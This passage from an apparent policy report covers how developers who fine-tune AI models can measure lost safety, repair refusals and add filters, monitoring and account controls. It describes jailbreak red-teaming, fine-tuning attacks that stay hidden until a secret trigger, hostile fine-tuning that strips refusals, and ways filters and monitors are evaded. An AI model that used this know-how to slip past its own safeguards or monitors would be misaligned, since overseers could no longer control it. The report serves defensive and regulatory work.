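Outsiders often cannot meet this requirement. A customer that fine-tunes through a hosted service never sees the weights. A developer that downloads open weights may know little about the training data or the upstream developer's own safety tests. It can still argue that it knows enough, but it must then allow a wider safety margin for what it does not know. The requirement is easiest to meet for a company that modifies its own model, and for a downstream developer whose upstream supplier is willing to share its files.

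If a model passes for a given risk, its provider does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model passes for every identified risk, the provider is also exempt from updating its report every six months. The provider must still justify its claim that the model passes in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

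### How many questions a comparison needs

The second condition depends on measuring small differences reliably, which takes more questions than many developers would expect. Suppose that a hazard benchmark has 500 questions, and that the original model answers 42% correctly and the modified model 45%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance from one set of questions to another, is:

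√(0.42 × 0.58 / 500 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 points

The observed rise is no larger than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 9, so the result is inconclusive. A test of this size would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true 3-point rise from the modification.

Statisticians commonly ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The corresponding multipliers are 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of questions needed for each model is:

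(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300

This assumes independent samples, as if each model had answered its own set of questions. A developer can measure the change much more precisely by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong then add almost no noise. Suppose the modified model alone is right on 9% of the questions and the original alone on 6%. The standard error with 500 questions falls to 1.7 points, and about 1,300 questions are enough to detect a 3-point rise. WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, which is just about enough for this paired comparison, but only 408 on chemistry, which is too few.

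Pairing requires the original model's individual answers. The WMDP scores Microsoft publishes for models in its catalogue give a rough idea of how an original model performs, but they are overall scores from someone else's test run, so they cannot be used for pairing.

A regulator should be wary of a rule that lets a model pass whenever a test shows no significant rise. Such a rule rewards small tests, because a developer that asks fewer questions is less likely to find a significant rise. The Code partly guards against this by listing adequate sample sizes and statistical power among the marks of a valid evaluation, and by requiring a safety margin for measurement error. A stricter approach is to decide in advance the largest rise that would not matter, and to accept the model only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. With 500 unpaired questions, the model in the example would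 fail unless the regulator tolerated a rise of 9 points.

Running many benchmarks makes false alarms more likely. If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an unchanged model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The developer can repeat a failed test with new questions, but should report both results.

A modest test can often detect a change in refusals. On Cisco's 400 harmful requests, the gap between its security model and Meta's chat version of Llama was 8.5 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

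### Showing that the model cannot do the harm

A developer that cannot make the comparison can try an inability argument, which Goemans and colleagues define as a case that a system is incapable of the harm even without safeguards. They contrast it with a control argument, that the system cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it, and a trustworthiness argument, that a capable system will consistently behave well.

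An inability argument concerns only what the modified model can do, while the Code's test compares it with the original. A modified model can be much more capable than the original and still be unable to help an attacker. It can also match the original's capabilities exactly and be dangerous, if the original was acceptable only because of its safeguards. An inability argument requires no reference model or information from the upstream developer, so it is more practical for many outsiders.

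Goemans and colleagues work through an example for cyberattacks. The developer lists the attack scenarios and turns each into proxy tasks, such as "capture the flag" exercises in which the model tries to break into a practice system. It then measures the model's performance, in some cases by having people attempt the tasks with the model's help. To support the claim, the results should show that the model does not raise an attacker to the next skill level, for instance from technical non-expert to cybersecurity apprentice. The developer must also explain why the tasks represent real attacks and why the testers could not have got better performance from the model.

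A developer with a weak model can use a less demanding version of this argument. In a sample policy for companies well behind the leading edge, METR proposes treating a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if it passes two checks. Its general capability must be below that of the best models of early 2024, and it must score substantially lower than both those models and human experts on hazard benchmarks. This would suit many small specialist models. But the strongest open models passed the early-2024 level long ago, and a developer that starts from one of them will need the full argument, which it may not be able to make.

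Inability arguments can also fail later if someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities or connects it to better tools. Goemans and colleagues include a plan to watch for new kinds of attack after deployment and to revise the case if any appear. They note that nobody can effectively withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so an argument for releasing one may have to account for changes further in the future.

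### Choosing a route

The test results point towards one route or the other:

- If capability has not risen and refusals have held, the developer can take the low-risk route by comparison. It must also keep any outside protections on which the original's safety depended. A model that was acceptable behind the upstream developer's filters may not be acceptable without them.
- If capability has not risen but refusals are weaker, the developer can still take the low-risk route if it can show inability. Otherwise it needs to repair the refusals or add other safeguards, which puts it on the mitigation route.
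- If hazardous capability has clearly risen, only an inability argument can keep the model on the low-risk route.
- If the tests cannot settle the matter, the developer can run more of them or treat the model as dangerous and mitigate.

In the last case, controlling access may be cheaper for a small firm than finding 4,300 good questions on an obscure hazard. That is a legitimate choice, and having two routes means that an inconclusive test does not have to end the project. The developer should still keep the test results, because they show what its safeguards have to contain.

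### What hosted fine-tuning services check

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service run some checks of their own. According to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, instructions for self-harm, threatening harassment and sexual content involving minors. If more examples fail than a category's threshold allows, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The customer can then change its data and train again.

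Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks that the company runs when customers fine-tune GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini on its Azure cloud service. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and looks for the same kinds of content. If the model produces harmful content above an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy it. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check, and customers cannot change the thresholds.

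These checks are a useful minimum. Before a model reaches users, they can detect that it has become abusive or has lost many of its refusals. But they mainly look for harmful content, and neither guide describes a test of how well the model can carry out a cyberattack or guide work with pathogens. The guides also don't describe a comparison with the original model, so a model may get noticeably worse and still pass. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

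A pass is also weak evidence to show a regulator. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not, without the scores behind it. Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer complained that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. The developer was told that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring. This is one user's account, but it is a good reason to record the date and outcome of every check.

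Deliberate evasion is harder to catch. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes attacks in which the training data looks harmless and the model behaves well under evaluation until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows. The researchers built an AI agent to audit fine-tuning jobs, and it caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

Fewer developers will benefit from OpenAI's checks. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. Microsoft still documents a fine-tuning service on its Foundry platform. Some of OpenAI's former customers will probably switch to open-weight models, and nobody will test their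 modified models unless they do it themselves. They can use tools such as Microsoft's, which runs simulated attacks against a customer's application and labels the severity of the responses.

### Which measures each form of access allows

A developer that chooses the mitigation route can use only the measures that its form of access permits. If the upstream developer hosts the model, it adds some safeguards itself. OpenAI can hold back a response while it runs extra checks, and can block an individual user of a customer's product. Microsoft filters prompts and answers by default, although customers can adjust the settings. A developer that hosts the weights itself has to supply all of these safeguards, and one that publishes the weights cannot enforce such safeguards.

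| Measure | Fine-tuned through the upstream developer's service | Weights hosted by the downstream developer | Modified weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the original | Yes, through the service only | Yes, with full access to open weights | Yes, but a fault found after release stays in circulation |
| Repair protections inside the model | Only through training that the service allows | Yes | Yes, but others can train them away |
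| Filter prompts and answers | Yes, by both companies | Yes, by the downstream developer | Only if each user chooses to |
| Check users and block accounts | Yes, by both companies | Yes, by the downstream developer | No |
| Limit the model's tools and network access | Yes, within the downstream developer's product | Yes | No |
| Monitor use | Yes, by both companies | Yes, by the downstream developer | No |
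| Withdraw the model | Yes, by either company | Yes | No, because copies remain |

Measures outside the weights stop working once a developer releases the modified weights, because a downloaded copy runs on someone else's machine. The EU's Code reflects this in its security rules, which end a provider's duty to protect a model's weights from theft once the provider makes them public. A developer that intends to publish the weights can therefore rely only on what they contain. It has to show that the model cannot do the harm, that the model adds no material risk beyond what is already public, or that its built-in protections will survive further training by people who want to remove them.

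## Repairing and strengthening the model's own protections

A model's refusal behavior is stored in its weights, so a developer can protect it during training and repair it afterwards. The results stay in the weights even when someone else downloads them. Later training can undo a repair, so the developer should screen its data first, repair refusals last, and then repeat the tests that decide its route, using the repaired model.

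### Screening the training data

A developer can exclude from its training data both examples in which a model complies with harmful requests and text that teaches a hazardous skill. A person can read through a few thousand examples, but a larger collection needs automatic screening.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to screen out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The first stage accepts any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage. A small classifier then scores the rest and rejects those above a set threshold. Screening took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the models.

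Removing data about a skill from training does not always remove the skill, as the recent release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Beijing company that publishes its models' weights. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the company's earlier K3 with much more training, so Moonshot was in effect modifying its own model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding material.

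Moonshot then tested how well the model could exploit real software flaws. In these demanding tasks, the model had three attempts to make programs such as the Linux kernel run code of its choosing, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the original K3 had solved 33.3%. The extra training would have added about 57 points, and screening prevented about a sixth of that gain.

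Much of the skill probably survived because exploiting a flaw draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Its stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which supports the argument that K3.1 Pro adds little to what attackers can already download. Compared with K3, the results would not support the low-risk route, because K3.1 Pro's score was more than double K3's.

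Moonshot could tell how little the screening had achieved only because it could compare the model with a version trained on unscreened data. Training a second version for comparison is expensive for a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, but a small firm can often afford a second fine-tuning run. Without one, the firm can't show what effect removing the data had, even if it reports what it removed.

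Screening can also miss harmful data. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that people can craft training data that passes a fine-tuning service's moderation but still makes the model behave harmfully.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The simplest protection during training is to mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals or safe answers. Customers of hosted services can do this too, since they only need to add the examples to the data they upload. Developers that run their own training can also limit how far the weights move from their starting point, because a model that changes less should lose less of its safety training.

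Lisa, a method that researchers published in 2024, combines both ideas. It alternates between short phases of training on safety examples and on the developer's own task:

1. Train on the safety examples for a fixed number of steps. A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. Record the weights at the end.
2. Train on the task data, with a penalty for moving away from the recorded weights. Record the weights again.
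3. Return to the safety examples, with a penalty for moving away from the weights recorded in step 2, and keep alternating until training ends.

In each phase, the training process tries to minimise:

f(w) + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w₀‖²

Here w stands for the model's current weights and w₀ for the weights at the end of the previous phase. The loss f(w) measures how badly the model does on the current phase's examples. The second term adds up the squared changes in the weights, and the developer chooses ρ to set how much that sum counts.

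The penalty pulls each weight back with a force of ρ times the distance it has moved. If the task data push a weight with a steady force g, the weight stops at a distance of g/ρ, so doubling ρ halves the movement. A high ρ preserves more refusals but may stop the model from learning the task.

Other methods restrict the direction in which the weights can change. They estimate which directions would most affect refusals and remove the part of each update that lies along them, so the weights can still change freely in other directions.

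*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that Lisa can make a model less accurate at its task. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether film reviews were positive, and made 10% of the training examples harmful to imitate an attack. After ordinary fine-tuning, 11.4% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, and it judged 92.4% of the reviews correctly. Lisa reduced unsafe answers to 1.9%, but accuracy fell to 74.5%. BDS, a method that scores or filters the training examples, reduced unsafe answers to 1.6% and kept accuracy at 91.6%.

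Lisa's effect on accuracy depended on the model and the task. On the same reviews, it lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by only about one point. Llama trained on school mathematics scored higher with Lisa than without it. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods as competitors to their own, and the original designers might have tuned them better. Developers still have to measure the effect on their own tasks, because these results vary too much to predict it.

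### Repairing refusals after fine-tuning

Developers can try to restore weakened refusals with more safety training. SafeChain, a dataset for this purpose, pairs about 50,000 harmful requests with safe answers that include step-by-step reasoning. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) used it to retrain four models that other developers had fine-tuned to reason. All four models gave fewer harmful answers, but their scores on school mathematics fell by 13 to 25 percentage points.

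Li and colleagues propose a cheaper repair, called SafeReAct. They argue that training for a specialist skill masks a model's safety mechanisms without deleting them. This fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but refuse them less reliably. SafeReAct uses a temporarily damaged copy of the model to show what its safer behaviour looks like inside the network:

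1. Score the network's connections by how much they contribute to reasoning, and separately by how much they contribute to safe answers. The score multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the signal that reaches it.
2. Make a copy without the parts that rank in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety. This copy gives fewer harmful answers.
3. Give harmful requests to both models, with a reminder to the copy not to produce harmful content. Train the full model so that its internal activity resembles the copy's. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights, at every fifth layer. Layers are the successive stages through which a network processes text.
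4. Give the full model ordinary reasoning problems as well, and train it to keep its internal activity on these as it was before the repair.

The quantity to minimise combines steps 3 and 4:

α × (1 − t/2T) × L_align + α × (t/2T) × L_retain

L_align is the gap between the model and the safer copy on harmful requests, and L_retain is the gap between the model and its unrepaired version on ordinary problems. T is the total number of training steps, t is the number completed so far, and α sets the overall strength. Only L_align counts at the start, when t is zero, but the two gaps count equally by the last step. Li and colleagues trained for 300 steps on a single chip, without anyone having to write refusals for the model to imitate.

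For each model, the table gives the share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench (a standard set of harmful requests) and the share of correct answers on GSM8K (a test of school mathematics).

| Model | Before repair | After SafeChain | After SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B | 33% harmful, 88% correct | 27%, 63% | 0%, 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 7B | 45% harmful, 92% correct | 8%, 71% | 1%, 91% |
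| OpenThinker 7B | 43% harmful, 93% correct | 9%, 79% | 0%, 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 14B | 23% harmful, 94% correct | 7%, 81% | 0%, 94% |

SafeReAct also worked on specialist models. In a medical version of Llama 3 8B, it cut harmful answers from 66% to 6%, while the score on a test of medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. In a financial model, it cut harmful answers from 47% to 3%. The repaired reasoning models did not become noticeably overcautious, refusing at most 4% of harmless requests.

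The zeros in the table slightly overstate the improvement because JailbreakBench was not a fully independent test. Li and colleagues used its results to decide which parts of the network to cut from the copy. They took the safety examples for the scoring step from a second benchmark, AdvBench. On XSTest, which they used only for testing, harmful answers still fell from between 8% and 27% to between 2% and 5%.

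Zhang and colleagues' own method, SLDR, confines the repair to two layers. To find them, they strengthened and weakened each layer of the original model in turn, by 10% or 20%, and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "kill time". They chose the layer that most increased refusals when strengthened and the layer that most reduced them. They then trained an adapter on these two layers with 100 harmful requests and safe answers. Averaged over training sets with up to 20% harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe answers fell from 11.54% to 0.08%, and its accuracy on the film reviews barely changed.

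SLDR keeps accuracy high partly because it leaves the damaged model in use. It compares the model's internal activity on each request with its activity on known harmful and harmless requests, and switches the adapter on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones. The damaged model handles all other requests without the adapter, including any harmful ones that SLDR fails to recognise. The switch is software around the model, so SLDR suits a company that hosts the model but offers little protection once the company publishes the weights.

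Some repair methods restore safety-related parts of the original model, so they require an original that had safety training. Cisco started from a base model, so it had no earlier refusals to restore. A developer who starts from a base model has to add the protections, and could save work by starting from the chat version instead.

### Making protections survive further training

A company that publishes weights also has to consider people who will deliberately train the protections away. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make this harder. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning while training the model and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress.

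Such methods have proved weaker than published claims suggest. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best methods withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

Hossain and colleagues independently tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. They attacked the models in nine ways. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a model that has lost its abilities may comply with a harmful request but give useless answers. They graded each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it met the harmful request. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most harmful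 attack on it. Preliminary tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models are about as vulnerable.

One of the defences, TAR, lowered the worst result for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the model was much less useful even before an attack. The defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight points of that gap to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

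Tamper-resistant training is more useful against weak attacks and accidental damage. Hossain and colleagues also tried a limited attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned for this attack, cut the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence, CRL, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. A downstream developer that wants to limit accidental erosion of safeguards could therefore benefit if the upstream developer uses these methods, though they would not stop a determined attacker.

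Researchers are still working on the problem. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) works on stronger simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences weaken as training continues.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out from the start

The most durable protection so far comes from leaving hazardous material out of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on screened data and some on unscreened. Their strictest screen removed between 8% and 10% of the documents, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. When they then tried to teach the screened models the missing biology, the models substantially resisted through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier protections added after pre-training had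 withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, an experiment that may matter more to downstream developers. The screened models did not regain the missing knowledge, but a protection called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful requests, rapidly stopped working. This suggests that a firm that starts from a screened model is less likely to undo the protection by accident. However, the evidence covers only limited amounts of training. Cisco used 8 billion tokens in its first training stage alone, about 26 times as many as in these experiments.

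A downstream developer cannot add this protection to a finished model, because only the pre-training developer decides what data the model is pre-trained on. The downstream developer can choose an original model whose training data was screened, and can screen any text it adds. Moonshot screened at a later stage, when the model could already solve a third of the hacking tasks, which may be another reason so much skill remained.

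O'Brien and colleagues suspect that screening works for precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with a harmful request. Developers therefore still need to train a screened model to refuse harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues found that screened models, though they lacked the relevant facts, answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing them. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. A screened model with a web search tool may therefore be less safe than its test scores suggest.

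Hostile fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is also less demanding than it sounds. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The datasets and questions for WMDP, the hazard benchmark, cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need. The experiments also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about whether a screened frontier model could guide laboratory work.

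### What a developer can claim in a filing

A developer that hosts its model can present repaired refusals as one layer of protection. It should report how often the model gives harmful answers before and after the repair, on requests that it did not use to design or tune the repair. It should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests and how well it performs the intended task, because the developer will face pressure to switch off a repair that makes the product useless.

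Published results for one model are weak evidence that a protection will work on another. Li and colleagues applied circuit breaking, with the same settings, to two reasoning models of similar size. Harmful answers fell from 33% to 2% in the Llama version but rose from 45% to 47% in the Qwen version. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the method alone, so regulators should ask for tests on the model submitted to them and for new tests whenever the developer retrains it.

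A developer that wants to publish its weights needs to limit its claim to how many steps and tokens of hostile fine-tuning the protections withstood, what data the testers used, and how many settings they tried. It cannot infer that the protections will hold against someone who trains for longer. Outside testers have often found less resistance than the original papers reported, so a regulator should give independent attack tests much more weight than the developer's own.

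People who remove the protections will rarely have to file anything, because their training runs are too small to reach the EU's compute threshold, as Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The publisher's filing therefore has to account for what others could do with the weights. If a model has a dangerous skill and only its refusals prevent people from using it, the current evidence does not justify publishing the weights.

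## Filters, monitoring and account controls around the model

A developer that hosts its modified model can put safeguards, such as filters, between the user and the model. Fine-tuning the model erodes its refusals but not a filter that runs as a separate program, because the filter has its own weights. The developer can also change the filter's rules, or replace the filter, without retraining the model.

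### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a security company has fine-tuned a model to find software flaws and offers it through a website. When a user sends a request, the service first checks the login and looks up the account's permissions and history. This check doesn't stop someone using a stolen login, however carefully the company vetted the real customer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some recent attempts to misuse them relied on business customers' stolen credentials. It finds such cases hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

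An account's history can affect how the service treats later requests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

Next, an input filter scores the request for likely harm. If the score is below a threshold, the request goes to the model. Otherwise, the service blocks it or sends it elsewhere. The filter can miss a harmful request that looks ordinary or stop a harmless one that looks suspicious.

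A service can pass flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered any request that the filters flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and the service told the user about the switch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For a downstream developer, the obvious choice of weaker model is the original, before modification. If the original is acceptable with its own safeguards, sending it the flagged requests withholds only the capability that the modification added.

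If a request reaches the modified model, the model answers or refuses it. Fine-tuning is more likely to have damaged this step than any other, and even strong refusal training leaves gaps. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

An output filter then checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and cuts it off if the score gets too high. A good filter can still fail if it is implemented badly. In a test of Anthropic's filters, one participant seemed to have beaten them completely, but only because an error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer. Developers should therefore test the whole service as users will use it.

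The service also logs the request, the answer, the scores and the account. These logs help detect misuse that is split into many tasks across several sessions and accounts, where each exchange may look harmless by itself. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can take this form, and it introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 for this reason. An attacker who works slowly or divides the work among several companies' models may still escape notice.

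Software or a human reviewer examines the flagged exchanges alongside the rest of the account's activity and decides whether misuse occurred. Too many false alarms can overwhelm this review. If the reviewer confirms misuse, the company can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. The user may then open another account, so the company also needs a way to recognise returning users.

Suspending accounts helps mainly because it limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through. An attacker who tries 14 times has about an even chance of at least one success. If the company suspends the account after three flags, the chance falls to about 14%.

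Developers also have to find and repair weaknesses after launch. Anthropic pays outsiders who report serious jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and signs of new attacks. It has also drafted a scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it.

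In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The industry then had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results as the reported jailbreak.

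### Guard models that a downstream developer can run

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as acceptable or unacceptable. Several are free to download. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, labels text and images according to a standard list of hazards. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, has a "controversial" label for cases between safe and unsafe, and one version checks answers as the main model writes them.

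With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer writes a policy that the guard model applies to each piece of text, and can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says the model handles only text, but it shows its reasoning, and the developer can choose how much reasoning it does. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

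A general list of hazards suits a specialist product badly. A filter that blocks talk of hacking would block most of a security company's legitimate business. Anthropic has published the rules behind Fable 5's cyber filters, and they are a useful model for a domain policy because they sort requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems.
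- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system to find its weaknesses. Whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission.
- **Low-risk dual use** leans towards defence, such as finding flaws that other widely available tools can already find.
- **Benign use** covers work such as debugging, installing security updates and analysing logs.

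Anthropic aims to block the first two categories for general users and also blocks a large share of the third as a safety margin. A security company that has confirmed its clients are authorized to test a system could reasonably allow the second category, but a company that sells a coding assistant to the public should not.

The policy should describe permitted requests as carefully as forbidden ones. To set the threshold, the developer needs harmless requests from its own users. A threshold set on general conversations will probably produce far more false alarms among specialists, whose ordinary questions are closer to the forbidden ones. The developer also needs harmful requests that it did not use for tuning, to measure how many the filter catches. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves the choice of categories, definitions and thresholds to the developer.

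### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to generate examples of each kind, then translated, rephrased and disguised the examples to vary them. They then trained one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs. They found that the list of permitted content was essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

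For the first test, they invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants had ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To succeed on a question, an attack had to extract at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but none of the attacks in their 113 reports worked on all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

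A second version, built to block information on chemical weapons, was far more practical. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training. With the filters, the model blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% with refusal training alone. The filters raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Human testers spent their 3,000 hours attacking only the earlier prototype, which refused nearly half of all traffic.

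Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute the filters need and made them harder to bypass. They replaced the separate input and output checks with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer together with the question. They also introduced two-stage screening, in which a lightweight first check examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to image recognition, where a lightweight first check rejected most negative examples.

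In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on the main model's internal activity:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activity values at the current token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger an alert. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already computed x. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

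The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score gave nearly equal weight to the probe and a separate classifier. The table compares the successive systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it succeeded on more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to last generation | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
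|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output filters) | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The newest system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, if the last generation added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured. It is less certain that the newest system is harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the last generation's rate, they would have expected 3.7, but would still have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the drop is smaller in their own comparison, where the last-generation system refused only 0.073%.

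No tester in the paid programme found an attack that succeeded on all eight questions against either two-stage system. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Government testers have also found weaknesses in Constitutional Classifiers before and after deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

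A downstream developer that holds the weights can train its own probe. Cao and colleagues' probes kept working after fine-tuning, which is encouraging, but the researchers did not test them against people trying to evade the probes. A developer should therefore test its probe again after each modification. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has to use a separate guard model instead.

### Why most alarms are false

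Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose that a service receives one million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. Human reviewers would need about 84 hours a day to check every alarm at five minutes each. A second filter that runs only on flagged requests can make the work manageable. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it leaves about 9 true alarms and 50 false ones a day.

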